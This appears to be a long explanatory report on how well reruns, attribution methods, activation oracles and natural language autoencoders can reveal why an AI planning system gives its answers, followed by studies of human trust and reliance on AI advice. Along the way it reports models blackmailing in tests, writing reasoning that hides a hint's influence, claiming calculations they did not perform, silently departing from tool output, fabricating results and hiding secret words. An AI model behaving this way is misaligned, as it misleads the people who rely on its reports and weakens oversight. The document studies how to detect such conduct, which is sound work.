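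The stated motive seems to have had little effect on the blackmail. Macar and colleagues don't treat this as proof that the models lacked such a motive, because their method tests only the written text, and a motive could affect the outcome without being written down.

They also found that the effect of editing a chain of thought depends on where the new sentences come from. Sentences written by hand or copied from another model tended to have little effect on the outcome. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the blackmail. Some earlier editing tests may therefore have underestimated how much models use their written reasoning.

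In another experiment, Macar and colleagues took 40 chains of thought from a version of DeepSeek-R1 that a hint had influenced but that never mentioned the hint. They removed the hint from the question and had the model continue the reasoning from different points. The more of the old reasoning they kept, the more often the model reached the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. The hint had apparently influenced many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider, so someone cross-examining the model line by line might find no false statement.

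The officer usually can't use this method himself, because it requires the full chain of thought and a way to make the model continue from the middle of it. Companies that hide the original reasoning provide neither. He can still rerun the whole request.

### An invented example: two routes to a depot

Suppose a planning system must choose between two routes. In the request, route A is 55 km long and crosses a bridge with a 30-tonne limit, route B is 40 km long and has no such bridge, and each loaded truck weighs 38 tonnes. Over 20 runs, the system picks B 19 times and cites the bridge's weight limit. The staff then run two altered versions of the request 20 times each.

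| Version of the request | Runs that pick route B |
|---|---|
| As written | 19 of 20 |
| Weight limit removed | 18 of 20 |
| Weight limit kept, distances made equal | 4 of 20 |

Removing the limit made no detectable difference. A drop of one run could easily be chance, although with so few runs the staff can't rule out a true drop of as much as 25 percentage points. The distances clearly mattered. If making them equal had no effect, a gap as wide as 19 against 4 would occur about twice in a million such comparisons.

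So the system chose B largely because it was shorter. The weight limit alone wasn't enough, since the last version still included it and the system picked A in 16 of 20 runs. Anyone who believed the explanation would have expected B nearly every time. Route B was still the right recommendation, but the staff now know that the system may send 38-tonne trucks over a 30-tonne bridge when the other road isn't shorter. Something also favours A when the distances are equal, perhaps that it comes first in the request, which the staff could test by swapping the order.

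Now suppose that the last version had also produced B in 19 of 20 runs. Both facts could still have mattered, because each might have been enough without the other. When the staff removed the limit, the shorter distance still favoured B, and when they made the distances equal, the limit still did. To test this, they would have to remove both at once. If B then fell to 9 of 20 runs, about what a coin toss would give, either fact was enough by itself, and the explanation was right about the bridge but left out the distance. If B stayed at 19, the staff would have to look for a cause elsewhere in the request.

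An edit can change more than the fact it is meant to test. If the staff make the distances equal by lengthening route B to 55 km, they may also push the trucks close to the limit of their fuel, so they should try shortening route A to 40 km as well. The number of combinations also grows quickly with the number of facts. Testing every combination of five facts takes 32 versions, or 640 runs at 20 runs per version.

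### What it costs a working team

The three versions of the route request took 60 runs. At a minute each, they take an hour one after another, or a few minutes if software sends them together. Karvonen and colleagues' investigations cost one or two dollars each and tested 5 to 15 altered versions, using 150 to 450 responses per "why" question.

This kind of questioning is likely to be limited more by skill than by money. Somebody has to get the whole request, including any hidden instructions the application adds, think of reasons the system didn't give, change one fact without changing others, and avoid reading much into a difference as small as 19 against 18. An officer who knows roads and trucks is well placed to suggest the missing reasons, but may need help with the rest.

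Reruns are harder when the AI teammate acts as well as advises. A team can't safely use a live database to test how often an agent would delete it, so it needs a copy of whatever the agent was working on. Long tasks also take longer to repeat. If a task takes one of Army Cyber Command's agents two days, running it twenty times would take 40 days of agent time, although the runs could happen in parallel. Resampling is even more demanding, since 100 continuations for each sentence in a 60-sentence chain of thought add up to 6,000. Macar and colleagues consider their method better suited to later analysis than to monitoring a system as it works.

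The officer with a free afternoon could run the route test before he briefs his commander. He won't have time once the trucks are moving, so his staff would have to run the tests in advance on the kinds of requests they expect to make.

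## Explaining an answer from the model's internal activity

Reruns can show the officer which facts in a request change the recommendation, but not how the model uses those facts to reach it. Several methods are meant to show this without relying on the model's own account. Some produce scores or diagrams, and the newest produce ordinary English. The English is much easier to read, but a language model writes it, so the officer is again relying on a language model's account.

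### Scoring the parts of a request

Feature attribution methods score each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. The best known are LIME, from 2016, and SHAP, from 2017. Both compute the scores by hiding parts of the input and measuring how the output changes, so neither needs the model's activations. The staff did much the same by hand in the route example.

Suppose a request contains a report that the southern bridges are weak and a list with the northern road at the top, either of which might favour the northern road. The staff run the request with both features, with each one alone, and with neither, and estimate how often the system recommends the northern road in each case.

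| Bridge report included | Northern road listed first | Recommends northern |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 50% |
| Yes | No | 58% |
| No | Yes | 69% |
| Yes | Yes | 73% |

SHAP uses Shapley values, which CC-SHAP also relies on. A fact's Shapley value is its average effect over every order in which one could add the facts. Adding the bridge report first raises the figure from 50 to 58, and adding it second raises it from 69 to 73, so

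*φ*(report) = ½[(58 − 50) + (73 − 69)] = 6

*φ*(list order) = ½[(69 − 50) + (73 − 58)] = 17

The two values add up to 23 points, the whole rise from 50 to 73. LIME instead fits a simple sum to the results:

*p*(northern) ≈ *b*₀ + *b*₁ × (report included) + *b*₂ × (northern first)

It normally gives more weight to versions closer to the original. With equal weights, it would also give 6 and 17 here. In both methods, the order of the list counted almost three times as much as the bridges.

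Averaging also deals with the problem from the route example, where either of two facts is enough by itself. If the system picked route B in 95% of runs with either fact or both, and in 45% with neither, SHAP would give each fact 25 percentage points.

Long text is much harder to analyze this way. Testing every combination of 20 words would take more than a million versions, so the software has to test a sample or group the words. A thousand-word request produces a thousand scores, most of them tiny, and they can mislead because words depend on one another (hiding "not" reverses a sentence). The methods also explain one number at a time, such as the probability of "northern", and an 800-word plan has no such number. Scoring every word of the plan against every word of the request would give 800,000 scores, and none would show what the model did with the words.

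### Naming what is active inside

The numbers in a model's activations are hard to read individually because each one usually takes part in representing many different things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a list of activations *h* as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

*h* ≈ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

Each *d*ᵢ is a fixed list of numbers called a feature, and *f*ᵢ is how strongly that feature is active. Training penalises the network for reconstructing *h* badly and for using too many features at once. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that training doesn't reward features that people can understand. After training, a person or another model names each feature by looking at the texts in which it is most active. The name may be wrong because it describes something that tends to appear alongside what the feature responds to.

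For the officer's request, the active features might include "bridges", "military logistics" and "first item in a list", along with many about grammar and punctuation. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations. To try to reduce this number, the researchers averaged the activations over a whole turn of a conversation before looking for features. In one transcript, a model wrote that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it was 95. The most active ordinary features were about digits and arithmetic, but the most active averaged feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles. An AI judge preferred the averaged features as a description 77% of the time. They were less useful for identifying which of ten turns they came from (74% against 95% for ordinary features), because they leave out specific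 words.

Neel Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, found them good for suggesting unexpected explanations. But he says in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that simpler tools did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect. One of those tools is a linear probe, a formula trained to recognise a single concept in the activations. So a sparse autoencoder might suggest to the officer that list order mattered, but he would need another method to test it.

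### Tracing the links

Attribution graphs, which showed how Claude actually adds 36 and 59, link such features to one another and to the output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built a replacement model that imitates Claude 3.5 Haiku but uses 30 million features in place of its neurons. They then traced which features contributed to a given answer.

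The researchers gave Claude the text "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". A shortcut from Dallas straight to Austin also contributed. To check the longer path, they replaced the Texas features with California ones in the original model, and the model answered "Sacramento".

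An explanation from internal activity is close to the causal account an officer wants, because it identifies a step on the way to the answer and researchers can test whether that step mattered. It can also expose invented reasoning. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes Claude solving problems step by step. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, features for the square root of 64 were active, consistent with its written steps. For the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that led to it.

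The evidence that the model worked backwards is stronger than the evidence that it did no calculation, because the researchers could see it working backwards, while the method misses so much that a calculation could have gone unnoticed. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then saw only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. According to Knowledge Atlas' summary of *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on methods, the largest replacement model predicted the same most likely next token as the original on only 50% of prompts. The researchers correct for the differences on each prompt by adding terms they can't interpret. They also copy the original model's attention patterns without explaining them, so a graph might show that information about the northern road reached the answer but not why the model attended to it.

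The replacement model can produce the right outputs through different steps from the original model's. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* used a toy model whose workings the researchers knew. The replacement turned a chain of several steps into a set of one-step links, and the penalty that keeps the number of active features low encouraged this. A graph with that fault might show Dallas leading directly to Austin when the original model had used Texas as an intermediate step.

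Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained reader can spot the key mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture in one or two hours, before any follow-up experiments. These times are for short prompts, often only tens of words long. An officer's request with road reports attached could easily run to thousands of words.

### Asking questions of the activations

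An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, make one from a copy of the model they want to study. They write a question with placeholder tokens in front of it, and at each placeholder they add an activation *v* from the original model to the copy's own activation *h*:

*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v*/‖*v*‖

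The bars denote a vector's length, so the formula makes the added activation as large as the one already there. The method is much like concept injection, except that the researchers train the copy to report what they injected.

The oracle trains on about a million questions with known answers. Some questions are about instructions the original model had received, such as to talk like a pirate. Others are yes-or-no questions about a text, and the largest group is about the words just before or after the activation. Training an oracle for a model with 8 billion weights took only 10 hours on one high-end chip.

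In one test of whether oracles could uncover a model's secrets, the researchers used models trained to hint at a secret word without writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations. Oracles matched or beat every other method on three of four such tasks. But they often gave wrong answers, and they had not been trained to express uncertainty.

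Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tested these oracles on a model doing ordinary reasoning. They found 49.4% of the answers too vague to be useful, such as that the model was "uncertain about its calculations". Specific answers were often wrong. While the model worked on a problem about arranging plates, the oracle's answer was that the model was considering the letters in the word "BANANA". For a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, the answer included eggs laid by two hens.

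A correct answer can also mislead, because the oracle may have reconstructed the text and answered from that, as anyone reading the text could. Much of its training rewards recovering nearby words. Jakkli and colleagues call this problem text inversion. To control for it, they gave the model logic puzzles with or without a necessary fact and took activations from phrases that were identical in both versions. The oracle gave the same verdict on whether anything was missing in 53 of 54 cases, and it never identified the missing fact.

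They also ran a test very close to the officer's problem, using questions on which a model changed its answer to suit the user but never mentioned the user in its reasoning. They asked the oracle whether the user had influenced the answer. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.60 at best. A probe trained on the same activations scored 0.77, but the researchers tested it on its own training data, so its score on new data would probably be lower.

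Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, think earlier tests made oracles look worse than they are. On a similar task, the original oracle's yes-or-no answers were right only half the time because it tended to answer "No" whatever the question. But the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" still distinguished the cases well, with a score of 0.83. The information had reached the oracle, though someone reading only its answers would have learned nothing. This bias toward "No" can't fully explain the results of Jakkli and colleagues, because they had already used a score that allows for it.

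Bauer and colleagues made oracles less vague and less prone to hallucination by training them on better questions and giving them activations from several layers. They also suggest asking the same question repeatedly. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When they kept an answer only if at least eight of ten attempts agreed on it, 94.3% of the answers were right, but only 19.4% of the items had such an answer.

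Agreement doesn't help if an oracle makes the same mistake every time, and Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training can cause this. They trained oracles on models that were each hiding a word. One might expect an oracle to become an expert on the model it had trained on, but it became worse at naming that model's word:

| Oracle trained on | Names the hidden word |
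|---|---|
| The original model, with nothing to hide | 94% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% |

These figures come from the models that showed the effect most clearly. The word was still detectable in the oracle's own activations, so the oracle had in effect learned not to report it. A company that trained an oracle on the model it sells could give the oracle the same blind spots without noticing.

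The job may not require a trained oracle. *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) uses a store of 26 million activations, each saved with the text around it. An AI agent looks up the stored activations most similar to a new one, guesses what they have in common, builds a probe for that concept, subtracts it and searches again. This method beat both sparse autoencoders and activation oracles at finding and detecting concepts. A specialist can check the agent's work because it returns the probes and a log of every step. The method identifies which concepts are present, but not what they caused.

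### Turning an activation into text and back

Oracles need questions with known answers for their training, and nobody has an answer key for what a model was "thinking". In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a method that doesn't need one. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together:

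1. The *verbaliser*, a copy of the model under study, receives an activation *h* in place of a word and writes a few short passages describing it.
2. The *reconstructor*, made from the same model's earlier layers, reads only that description and produces an activation *ĥ*.

The training tries to make the reconstructed activation as close as possible to the original, by reducing

*L* = E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

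where E is the average over many activations. The researchers report the share of variance recovered:

share = 1 − *L* / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

Here *h̄* is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. For three Claude models, the score was between 0.6 and 0.8, so converting the activations to English and back lost 20% to 40% of the variation.

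*L* does not require the description to be readable. When the researchers started from plain copies of the model, the verbaliser produced nonsense. They therefore first trained it on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had read passages and imagined what a language model would be thinking at the end of each. The verbaliser therefore starts by imitating one model's guesses about another, which later training has to correct.

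The method has helped researchers find real causes of a model's behavior. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. In one conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the user mentioned vodka and long before the reply began, which led the researchers to suspect the training data. They then found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

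Another case could easily come up with an AI teammate. Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the tool's result. The descriptions of its internal activity suggested that it had used an answer it worked out beforehand. References to deception appeared only as it wrote the answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive. An attribution graph confirmed that the earlier calculation had influenced the answer more than the tool's output.

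Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also tested the method in an auditing game. A version of Claude Haiku 3.5 had been trained to do whatever it believed would score well with a reward model, the program that rates replies during training. This gave it dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, and an AI agent had to discover the motive behind them. With a natural language autoencoder but no access to the training data, the agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. Without the autoencoder, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for reading activations.

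That is a large improvement on a hard task, but the agent still failed at least 85% of the time. A team that had picked a later layer would also have missed the answer, because an autoencoder trained on that layer often captured particular habits but not the motive.

### Two accounts to check

These descriptions are sometimes false. When Claude was writing a couplet about a rabbit, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text. For a passage on Korean history, another named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. False claims about the text were common throughout training.

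The officer would therefore have two accounts to check, the planning system's and the verbaliser's. If they disagreed, he wouldn't know which was wrong. If both mentioned the bridges, their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seems, because the verbaliser began as a copy of the same model and learned which reasons sound sensible from the same human text.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that the training can't show whether a description is true, because the description only has to identify an activation. A clerk can likewise fetch "the file with the coffee stain" without learning what is in it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an example from a similar system by Chalnev. The system's descriptions were specific enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 in 95.7% of cases, but simple probes were better at classifying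 the same activations.

Anthropic's own results partly support the objection. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions, removing a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than removing a false one. But removing a false claim on a related subject worsened it more than removing an irrelevant one. So a false claim can help the reconstructor, presumably because it indicates the right general subject.

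They reply that editing a description can change what the model does. In the couplet, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. About half the time, the model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead. In another test, the model's instructions implied a reward for even numbers, and it gave an even number when the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made it give odd numbers more often.

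I think this shows that the descriptions capture something the model uses, but not that they describe it correctly. As the critics point out, the reward result would be the same whether the activation represented a belief about rewards, a record of the instructions or just a bias towards even numbers. An officer would want to know which, because a system that seeks rewards might also do so in other situations.

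### What the developers recommend

Anthropic's researchers read the descriptions for themes rather than relying on single claims. They trust a claim more if it recurs across several tokens, and try to confirm important findings with another method. In their tests on ordinary text, broad claims were true more often than specific ones, and recurring claims more often than isolated ones.

These tests covered only claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. Nobody has shown that the same rules work for claims about a model's reasons. A claim could also recur because the verbaliser is biased and repeats the same sensible-sounding reason at every token. Independent confirmation is better, and it worked well in the case of the rigged tool. But it requires a specialist with access to the model, and attribution graphs often give no useful answer.

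Researchers have since tried to make the descriptions more accurate. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) changed the training so that a description has to fit a range of possible activations instead of a single reconstructed one. They reported in September that this limited the growth of confabulation during training on three families of open models. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a reward for claims that a judge could verify from the text. Using the reward briefly at the end of training made checkable claims substantially more accurate, but using it throughout made the descriptions vague and full of hedges. Like human raters, a judge that sees only the text can't reward accuracy about the model's reasons.

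Bazzani and Mossing also tried the method on cases where a model fabricated results. They gave a small Qwen model clerical jobs with a broken tool, and kept the cases in which it invented a result and didn't admit it. Some descriptions of its activations contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggested that it represented the result as made up. The experiment's results varied too much between training runs to compare versions of the method, but even an occasional warning of this kind could be worth following up for anyone who relies on an agent's reports.

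### Whether the activations contain the reason

A better verbaliser won't help if the reason isn't in the activations. Bazzani and Mossing tested this with the kind of hint researchers use on chains of thought. They gave a Qwen model 30 multiple-choice questions with a mark beside each correct answer, then one with the mark beside a wrong answer. If the model got the last question wrong, they removed the mark and asked again to find out whether the mark had caused the error. A judge then tried to tell whether it had from a description of the model's activations.

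Performance improved early in training and then levelled off. Longer training didn't raise it, and neither did information from more layers or more of the text, though these changes helped with most other tasks. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a study led by Karvonen that tested whether several methods that read activations, including this one, could predict if changes to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. None of them did better than a model that had seen only the transcript.

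They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise, which seems plausible to me. The northern road's position in the list could raise the score for "northern" even if nothing in the model represents position as the reason, much as shoppers favoured the rightmost stockings without thinking about position. A complete and accurate description of the activations could then leave out that reason. The evidence so far comes mostly from small models, so larger ones may differ. For now, the officer would probably learn more about the effect of list order by reversing the list.

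### What a team could use

A working team needs a method that explains why the model gave its answer, is fast enough, makes sense to a non-specialist and works on the model the team uses, which is often closed and commercial.

| Method | Does it answer "why"? | Is it fast enough? | Can a non-specialist read it? | Does it work on a closed model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Partly: it shows which parts of the request mattered | For a few facts, but not for long text | Yes, if there are only a few scores | Yes, through repeated queries |
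| Sparse autoencoders | No: they show what was active, not what it caused | Sorting through the features is slow | No | No |
| Attribution graphs | Yes, when they work, which is about a quarter of the time | No: hours for a short prompt | No | No |
| Activation oracles | Not reliably | Yes, once someone has trained one | Yes, but the errors are hard to spot | No |
| Natural language autoencoders | They suggest reasons to test | For selected tokens only | Partly: the English is easy, but judging it isn't | No |

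The J-lens, which ranks the words a model is inclined to write, has much the same strengths and weaknesses as a sparse autoencoder, but its output is easier to read.

Natural language autoencoders are slow to run on long transcripts. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 2,000-token plan would take about a million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover more than about 10,000 tokens of a transcript. An agent that works for two days would produce far more than that, so someone would have to choose which moments to examine. Averaging activations over a stretch of text reduces the number of descriptions needed. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, averaging made invented results easier to detect, as long as the stretch was no longer than the invented passage, but it hid a secret word that showed up mainly at one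 point.

The last column matters most for the officer. A commercial service sends him the model's text but not its activations, so only the developer can use most of these methods on its model. The public tools in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) produce attribution graphs for models with openly available weights, and Anthropic has also released natural language autoencoders for several such models. A team that ran its planner on one of these models could examine it directly, if it had the staff. It could also examine what an update changed. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, October 2026) applied the autoencoder method to the difference between a model's activations before and after further training. For most of the models tested, the method recovered a secret word that the training had added.

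With a closed model, the officer depends on what the developer chooses to examine and publish. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release, but on its own test cases, which did not include convoys. Such findings can still help him decide what to check. The case of the rigged tool, for instance, is a good reason to compare an agent's report with the tool's output, which he can do without access to the model's activations.

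## How explanations change people's trust and reliance

An officer who reads his planning system's reasons for choosing the northern road may pass the recommendation to his commander, check the bridges first, or make his own plan. The explanation can affect that decision whether or not it is faithful. In experiments, explanations have often led people to accept more of an AI's advice, including its wrong advice. Explanations have helped more when they gave people a quick way to check the advice.

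### Trust and reliance

The National Academies committee uses Lee and See's 2004 definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation where they are uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, such as following the agent's recommendation or letting it act alone. An officer who distrusts his planning system may rely on it anyway because he has no time to make a plan himself, while an officer who trusts it may still check a bridge if that takes two minutes. In Lee and See's account, people's workload and their confidence in their own ability also affect how much they rely on a system.

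Over-reliance means accepting a system's wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting its right advice. Both definitions judge a decision by its outcome, which can be unfair to the person who made it. If an officer picks the right road 65% of the time and the system does so 80% of the time, following the system is a sensible policy, even on a day when the system is wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) therefore distinguishes between judging reliance by its outcome and judging it as a strategy.

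Complementarity means that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. For this to happen, the person has to know *when* the system is wrong, which he can't learn from its average accuracy, and the two have to make different mistakes. If the officer misjudges the same roads as the system, it makes little difference whether he follows his own judgment or the system's.

### An invented example: 100 routes

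Suppose a system answers yes or no when staff ask whether a truck can safely use a route. It is right about 80 of 100 routes, and people working without it are right about 65. The staff see each answer and accept or reject it. Because the answer is either yes or no, rejecting a wrong answer gives the right one.

| What people see | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Team score |
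|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| The answer and a persuasive explanation | 76 | 18 | 78 |
| The answer and an explanation that helps them check it | 74 | 6 | 88 |

The team score can be worked out from the system's own score:

team score = 80 + (wrong answers rejected) − (right answers rejected)

With the persuasive explanation, people reject 2 wrong answers and 4 right ones, so the team scores 80 + 2 − 4 = 78, which is lower than the 80 the system scores alone. With the explanation that helps them check, they reject 14 wrong answers and 6 right ones, so the team scores 80 + 14 − 6 = 88.

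The persuasive explanation raised the score from 70 to 78, but the staff would have scored 80 by accepting every answer without reading it. A researcher who compared the explanation only with no explanation would miss this and call it a success. People accept 95% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones when they see the persuasive explanation, compared with 75% and 50% when they see only the answer. If those rates stayed the same, the explanation would raise the team's score only for systems that are right more than two thirds of the time. With a system that was right half the time, it would lower the score from 62.5 to 52.5.

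### Explanations and confidence scores

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) noticed this problem in earlier research in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* Several studies had reported that explanations made people more accurate, but in those studies the AI alone was more accurate than people and the AI together. In one study of spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI alone 87.0%, and the two together 74.6%. Explanations could improve that joint result just by persuading people to accept the AI's answers more often.

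The researchers therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. One group worked alone. The other groups saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some of them also saw an explanation. Each group had about 100 people. Participants learned after each question whether they had been right. Those judging reviews earned five cents for each right answer and a bonus for scoring above 90%, which they couldn't reach just by following the AI.

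For the reviews, the explanation highlighted words or phrases that supported the AI's answer. For the logic questions, it was a one- or two-sentence argument. The researchers took the arguments for right answers from a test-preparation book and wrote the arguments for wrong answers themselves, in the same style. These arguments contained no information about how the AI had reached its answer, so they are a fair test of how a plausible justification affects people when it isn't faithful at all.

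On all three tasks, people working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone. For the beer reviews, people alone scored 82%, the AI alone 84%, and people who saw the AI's answer and confidence 89%. Those who also saw an explanation scored 88%. Explanations made no significant difference to the overall score on any task.

This was partly because the explanations' effects cancelled out. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, people who saw explanations did slightly better when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes there were easy to spot, so people learned to be wary of it.

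They also tried giving the case for a second answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with its low-confidence answers less often, but the overall score still didn't improve, perhaps because people can suspect an answer without being able to find a better one. Yet people liked this version, so asking them whether the explanations helped would not have revealed the lack of improvement. When experts had picked the highlighted phrases for the beer reviews, 70% found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

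### What the averages show

To combine experiments that measure performance differently, researchers express each result as a standardised difference called Hedges' *g*:

*g* ≈ (average score of people with AI − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. Neither explanations from the AI nor displays of its confidence made a significant difference to either result, and the researchers suggested that the field should pay less attention to both.

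Who was better at the task mattered much more. When people were better than the AI, the two together beat either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments in the review used the same interface and equally accurate AIs for different tasks. In classifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI's answer over their own.

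Explanations can have effects even when the average effect is near zero. If half the experiments used persuasive explanations and half used ones that helped people check the AI's answers, the good and bad effects could cancel out. Vaccaro and colleagues suspected that the effect of an explanation depends on other features of an experiment, such as the type of AI, but had too few studies to tell.

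In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published an update restricted to generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. In *AutoAnalysis*, AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the data, finding 1,955 results in 420 papers. The overall pattern was the same. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35), although only 171 results allowed the second comparison.

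This time, people gained more from AI when it explained itself. But the gain was measured against people working alone, and a persuasive explanation would produce that gain if the AI was better than they were. In the invented example, a persuasive explanation raised the score from 70 to 78 even though people caught almost no errors. The experiments with explanations may also have differed from the others in ways that the analysis couldn't separate from the effect of the explanations.

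Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the studies in the 2024 review and found that only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions where participants learned whether they had been right. When people received both explanations and this feedback, human–AI teams tended to outperform the better of the human or the AI alone (*g* = 0.30, though the uncertainty range included zero). When people received explanations without feedback, the teams did worse than the better of the two (*g* = −0.31). Feedback might help people learn which kinds of explanation tend to come with right answers.

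None of these studies varied the feedback, so something else about them may explain the difference. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, people got feedback after every question, and adding explanations to the confidence score still didn't help. An officer planning convoys gets much less feedback, because he finds out how the northern road went but not how the southern one would have gone.

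### Making it cheaper to check

To account for these mixed results, Fok proposes that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. On this view, a description of the AI's reasoning isn't useful in itself. Suppose the planning system writes that it weighed distance, terrain and the enemy threat. Even if that is faithful, it gives the officer little he can check. If the system writes that page 4 of the engineers' report gives the southern bridge a limit of 30 tonnes, he can look at that page. Fok also argues that most tasks don't allow easy verification whatever the explanation, which would explain why so few experiments find complementarity.

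People have limited time, so the cost of checking matters as well. On average, a check saves more time than it takes if

*c* < *p* × *d* × *L*

where *c* is the time the check takes, *p* is the chance that the advice is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check finds the mistake, and *L* is the time lost by acting on wrong advice. Say the system is wrong 20% of the time and a wrong route costs an hour of replanning. Working out the route from scratch takes 20 minutes and finds every mistake, but saves only 0.2 × 1 × 60 = 12 minutes on average. Looking up a cited page takes 3 minutes and finds 70% of mistakes, which saves 8.4 minutes.

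A busy officer would therefore be reasonable to accept the recommendation when checking it would mean redoing the work, and to check it when he has a page number to look up. Some over-reliance may be a sensible response to checks that take a lot of work. If a wrong route could get people killed, though, *L* is much larger, and redoing the work may well be worth the effort.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when people see the evidence without the AI's argument. Their AI checked the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini. It searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, and people working alone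 did better.

Separate groups, averaging about 72 people each, then saw different parts of the AI's work. When the AI's verdict was right, people who saw only the search results and quotations were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, they did about as well as people without help (64.0% against 61.5%). People who also saw the reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong, evidently because the AI's argument persuaded them.

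This suggests that a reader is sometimes better off without the AI's conclusion. It doesn't show that people can recognize bad evidence, because the quotations may have been sound even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them. When the AI judged the sentences it was confident about and a majority vote of people with the quotations decided the rest, 91.3% of the answers were right, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone.

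In a later round, people from the same pool had become better at fact-checking. Their accuracy without help, across all the sentences, had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer helped them on the difficult sentences, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. A team that tested its explanations on new staff might get a different result from the same staff a few months later.

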